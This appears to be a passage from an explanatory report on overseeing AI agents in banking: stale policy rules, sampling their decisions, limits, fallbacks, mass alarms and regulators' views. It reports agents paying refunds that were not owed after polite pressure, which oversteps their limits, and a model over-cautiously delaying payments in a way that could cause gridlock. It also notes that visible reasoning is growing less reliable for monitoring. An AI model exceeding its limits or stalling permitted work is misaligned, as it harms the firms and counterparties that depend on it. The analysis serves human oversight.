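| $10 available, two $1 payments due, and an urgent $10 payment possible later | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 due, a 90% chance of receiving $2, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment later | Send only the $1 payment | 9 of 10 |
| Choose starting funds for three periods with uncertain receipts and payments | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

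The decisions were consistent, but consistency is a poor measure of quality. In the second case, if the bank has sent anything and the $2 fails to arrive, it cannot make the urgent payment. Sending $1 therefore carries the same 5% risk as sending $2 but clears a smaller payment. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the decision was not fully optimal.

The third decision was sensible, but in its reasoning the model underestimated the risk of having to borrow, at 0.00045. One missing receipt is enough to leave the bank short, so the risk under the odds in the question is about 0.018, or 40 times as high.

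In a further test, a newer agent filled in an online form about payment decisions. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human help, but the question listed verifying and flagging as possible responses, which made it easier to see that something was wrong.

None of these tests changed the rules partway through, and most of the questions stated the odds. A test of a policy shift could, for example, raise the cost of central-bank credit during the day and leave the agent to discover the change.

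### When agents stop to ask

Data from deployed agents show how often people and agents interrupt the work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and nearly one million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when a person interrupts it.

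New users of Claude Code interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasises that experienced users do not intervene much more often than new users.

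On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements, the nearest equivalent to a new policy.

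Anthropic acknowledges that these figures do not show that agents ask at the right time. An agent asks when it recognises its own uncertainty, but a rule that has changed without notice can still look clear in the agent's files, as it did to the identity-check agents. Nearly half of the actions by customers' agents were in software engineering, where a failed test quickly reveals many mistakes, and only a few percent were in finance.

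### Checking results without a daily profit or loss

An AI agent that checks identities or answers complaints has no daily profit or loss to test it against, but its firm can often test it another way. If a written rule determines the right answer, reviewers can redo a random sample of finished cases under the current policy and compare their decisions with the agent's, without waiting months for an outcome.

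Suppose staff recheck 20 cases a day. If the agent is wrongly applying a withdrawn rule in 10% of cases, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one error on the first day. If the rule affects only 1% of cases, the chance is 18% a day, and the first error takes five or six days to find on average. The firm can find errors much sooner by sampling the cases that the new policy concerns. The institution in Guda's account could probably have found the problem in the first few files by rechecking applicants above the new credit-score threshold.

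Reviewers must use the new policy, not the version in the agent's document store, or they will approve the agent's mistake. A firm can also keep a set of invented test cases with known answers and update the answers whenever a policy changes. Devanathan and colleagues often wrote theirs in pairs that began with the same customer message but had different facts and required different decisions. An agent that always gives the same answer fails at least one case in each pair.

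Sampling an agent's decisions measures only whether it follows the rules. A lending agent can apply current policy perfectly while its default probabilities are wrong, and the lender still has to wait for repayments to find out.

The number of steps an agent takes is an earlier but weaker signal. In Huang's tests, agents averaged 10.7 rounds of tool use per task before a change and 12.7 on the first affected task. The signal may be weakest in the agents that most need watching, because Singh and colleagues found that models that adapted well took 1.4 to 2.2 extra turns after a change, while those that adapted badly took less than one extra turn. Reading an agent's explanation of its work can't replace checking its results, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable basis for oversight.

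### Using announcements as triggers

Announcements should help agents more than they help conventional models, because an agent can read that a relief programme will end and then look for affected customers. The 72% recovery in Singh's tests suggests how valuable advance notice can be.

That figure would probably be lower for policy announcements, because Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly which condition had changed. A government announcement may leave a bank to work out which products, customers and dates it covers. Agents in the airline test made many mistakes even though they had documents containing the new rules.

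Language models might also help a bank decide which announcements deserve attention. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) simulated 30 traders with different attitudes to risk and had them react to 293 European Central Bank press conferences. The more the simulated traders disagreed, the more interest-rate markets tended to move afterwards. The correlation was about 0.5, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for simpler measures of the text, and it held for conferences from January 2025 onwards that the model had not seen. However, a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, and markets can move sharply after an announcement without changing in a lasting way. A bank could reasonably use such a signal to tighten limits for a day, but not to rewrite its agents' rules.

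The trigger should go to both the agents and a person who maintains the rules. That person can immediately mark the old rule as doubtful, hold the cases it affects, and have the agents' saved notes corrected. If the trigger goes only to the agents, each may interpret it differently.

### Limits on action and simple fallbacks

Limits are the trading safeguard that carries over most easily to AI agents, because they work even if nobody has noticed the policy change. A cap on sales per minute works whatever the program's reason for selling. Likewise, a cap on refunds works whether the agent has misread a new rule or given in to a persistent customer.

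Devanathan and colleagues found that when customers who did not qualify politely asked for an exception, roughly nine in ten agents made payments that the company did not owe. Most of the agents that refused had builders who made them complete a checklist before paying. A stricter design would put the check in ordinary software, so the payment system rejects ineligible requests whatever the agent decides.

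A firm needs a limit on its agents' combined activity as well as on each agent. If 1,000 agents can each pay out $1,000 a day, together they can pay out $1 million a day by following the same mistaken rule. Firms also need to limit what agents can access. At the institution Guda and colleagues describe, agents ran on accounts with far more access than their tasks required, because the access system was designed for employees with defined jobs.

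Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, need the tightest limits. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in a sample of one million. Holding those for approval would take far less work than reviewing every action.

Finding a good fallback is harder. Returning to an earlier version of the agent also restores the old rule. Erasing its memory removes useful notes as well as outdated ones. In Huang's tests, Gemini-4-Argon scored 50 on the first task after a change when it had partly outdated notes, and averaged 26 when it had none. The two figures cover different tasks, but the gap is large enough that erasing all the notes seems unwise.

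A better fallback is to reduce what the agent may do. The agent can keep gathering documents and drafting decisions while a person makes the final choice. For a few common requests, the firm could also switch to a short fixed procedure that staff have checked against the new policy.

### A thousand alarms at once

All these measures eventually send cases to staff, who can review only a limited number. Suppose a bank monitors 1,000 agents, and the monitoring for each agent raises a false alarm every 465 days on average, like the CUSUM chart described earlier. Staff would see about two false alarms a day. If they can review 50 agents a day, they have plenty of time to investigate each alarm.

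Then a policy change triggers all 1,000 alarms on the same day. The reviews take 20 working days. If staff finish 50 at the end of each day and every agent runs until its review, the agents complete 10,500 agent-days of work. At 100 decisions per agent per day, that is just over a million decisions under rules that may be wrong. Doubling the number of reviewers would still leave more than half a million.

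The bank therefore has to agree on a safe default before the shock, so that each agent switches to it when its alarm goes off and stays there until a person has reviewed it. The person on duty also needs the authority to switch every agent at once.

If two false alarms are expected per day and alarms are independent, chance alone would produce ten or more in a day only about once in 12,000 days. Alarms are unlikely to be fully independent when agents share software, but ten in a day is still a good reason to look for a common cause. Staff should then treat the alarms as one event and report it directly to whoever maintains the policy.

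Grouping also shortens the review queue. If the 1,000 agents use ten sets of instructions, staff can review five agents from each group on the first day and correct any wrong instructions. This works less well for agents that keep their own notes. If ten of the 100 agents in a group have saved a different mistake in their notes, a sample of five will miss all ten about 58% of the time. The bank should keep limits in place after the first correction and continue sampling.

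### When stopping does harm

Stopping all the agents may not be the safest default, because other people may depend on their work. Suppose bank A owes bank B $10 million, B owes C the same amount, and C owes it to A. Only A has money available. If A's agent pays B, the same $10 million can settle all three debts. If the agent stops, none is settled, even though nothing is wrong at B or C.

Aldasoro and Desai note that delayed payments can escalate into gridlock. In their experiments, the model held back the two small payments in all ten runs, even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%. This caution may do little harm at one bank, but if every bank's agent does the same, each bank waits for money that the others are holding. Markets face a similar problem when many trading algorithms withdraw together.

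Whether agents would stop together without a common rule depends partly on how they make decisions. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Agents that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive. They had learned to avoid the risk entirely because, during training, staying invested had occasionally cost them everything, while withdrawing always paid a little.

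Agents built on language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was in middling condition and its survival depended on what others did, the agents formed different expectations and behaved unpredictably. Giving each agent its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made their decisions more alike.

Other evidence suggests that language-model agents can behave alike. In the experimental markets of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the agents' final portfolio values varied less than those of human traders. Prices also stayed closer to the assets' underlying value, so similar behaviour was not harmful in those markets. The experiments did not include a policy shock, in which a misunderstanding shared by the agents would matter more.

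A rule that stops every agent after an alarm would create coordination even among agents that would otherwise have acted differently. Firms can reduce this risk with partial defaults that suit each task, such as these:

| Agent's task | Possible default until review | Harm from a complete stop |
|---|---|---|
| Checking identities | Hold only applicants affected by the new rule | Nobody can open an account |
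| Paying refunds | Pay small, clearly owed amounts and queue the rest | Customers wait for their own money |
| Sending bank payments | Make payments already due, within a fixed limit | Other banks run short of funds |
| Trading | Offer smaller amounts at wider spreads | Buyers or sellers disappear |

These defaults can still be wrong. If a government imposes sanctions, a payment that was due yesterday may be illegal today, and the firm should stop all affected payments. A firm should therefore decide in advance which kinds of announcement call for a full stop and which for reduced activity, then rehearse both. It could also restart agents in small groups to avoid sending a month of delayed orders or payments at once.

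### What financial authorities have said

Authorities have mostly given warnings and general principles about agents. Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026) describes an April 2026 International Monetary Fund paper that is more balanced than the article's headline suggests. The paper predicts that agents will lower costs, speed up transactions and improve the management of available funds, and it calls their use in payments experimental. It also warns that agents relying on similar models and signals could act in unison and strain the system.

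Researchers at central banks, speaking for themselves rather than their institutions, have proposed remedies. Anand and colleagues suggest circuit breakers to curb mass withdrawals, and say firms may need to know whether their customers use AI tools. Aldasoro and Desai call for rigorous testing, accountability and human oversight before AI agents run payment operations.

Guda and colleagues explain that the US model-risk guidance excludes AI agents, so banks have to govern them through their general risk-management practices. The exclusion avoids setting detailed rules for a fast-changing technology, but it means the guidance doesn't cover the systems that can act on a mistake most quickly.

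The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it, and it calls for stronger oversight of more autonomous systems. A bank with 1,000 agents would need to give someone that power over all of them at once, along with enough information to decide which ones should keep running.
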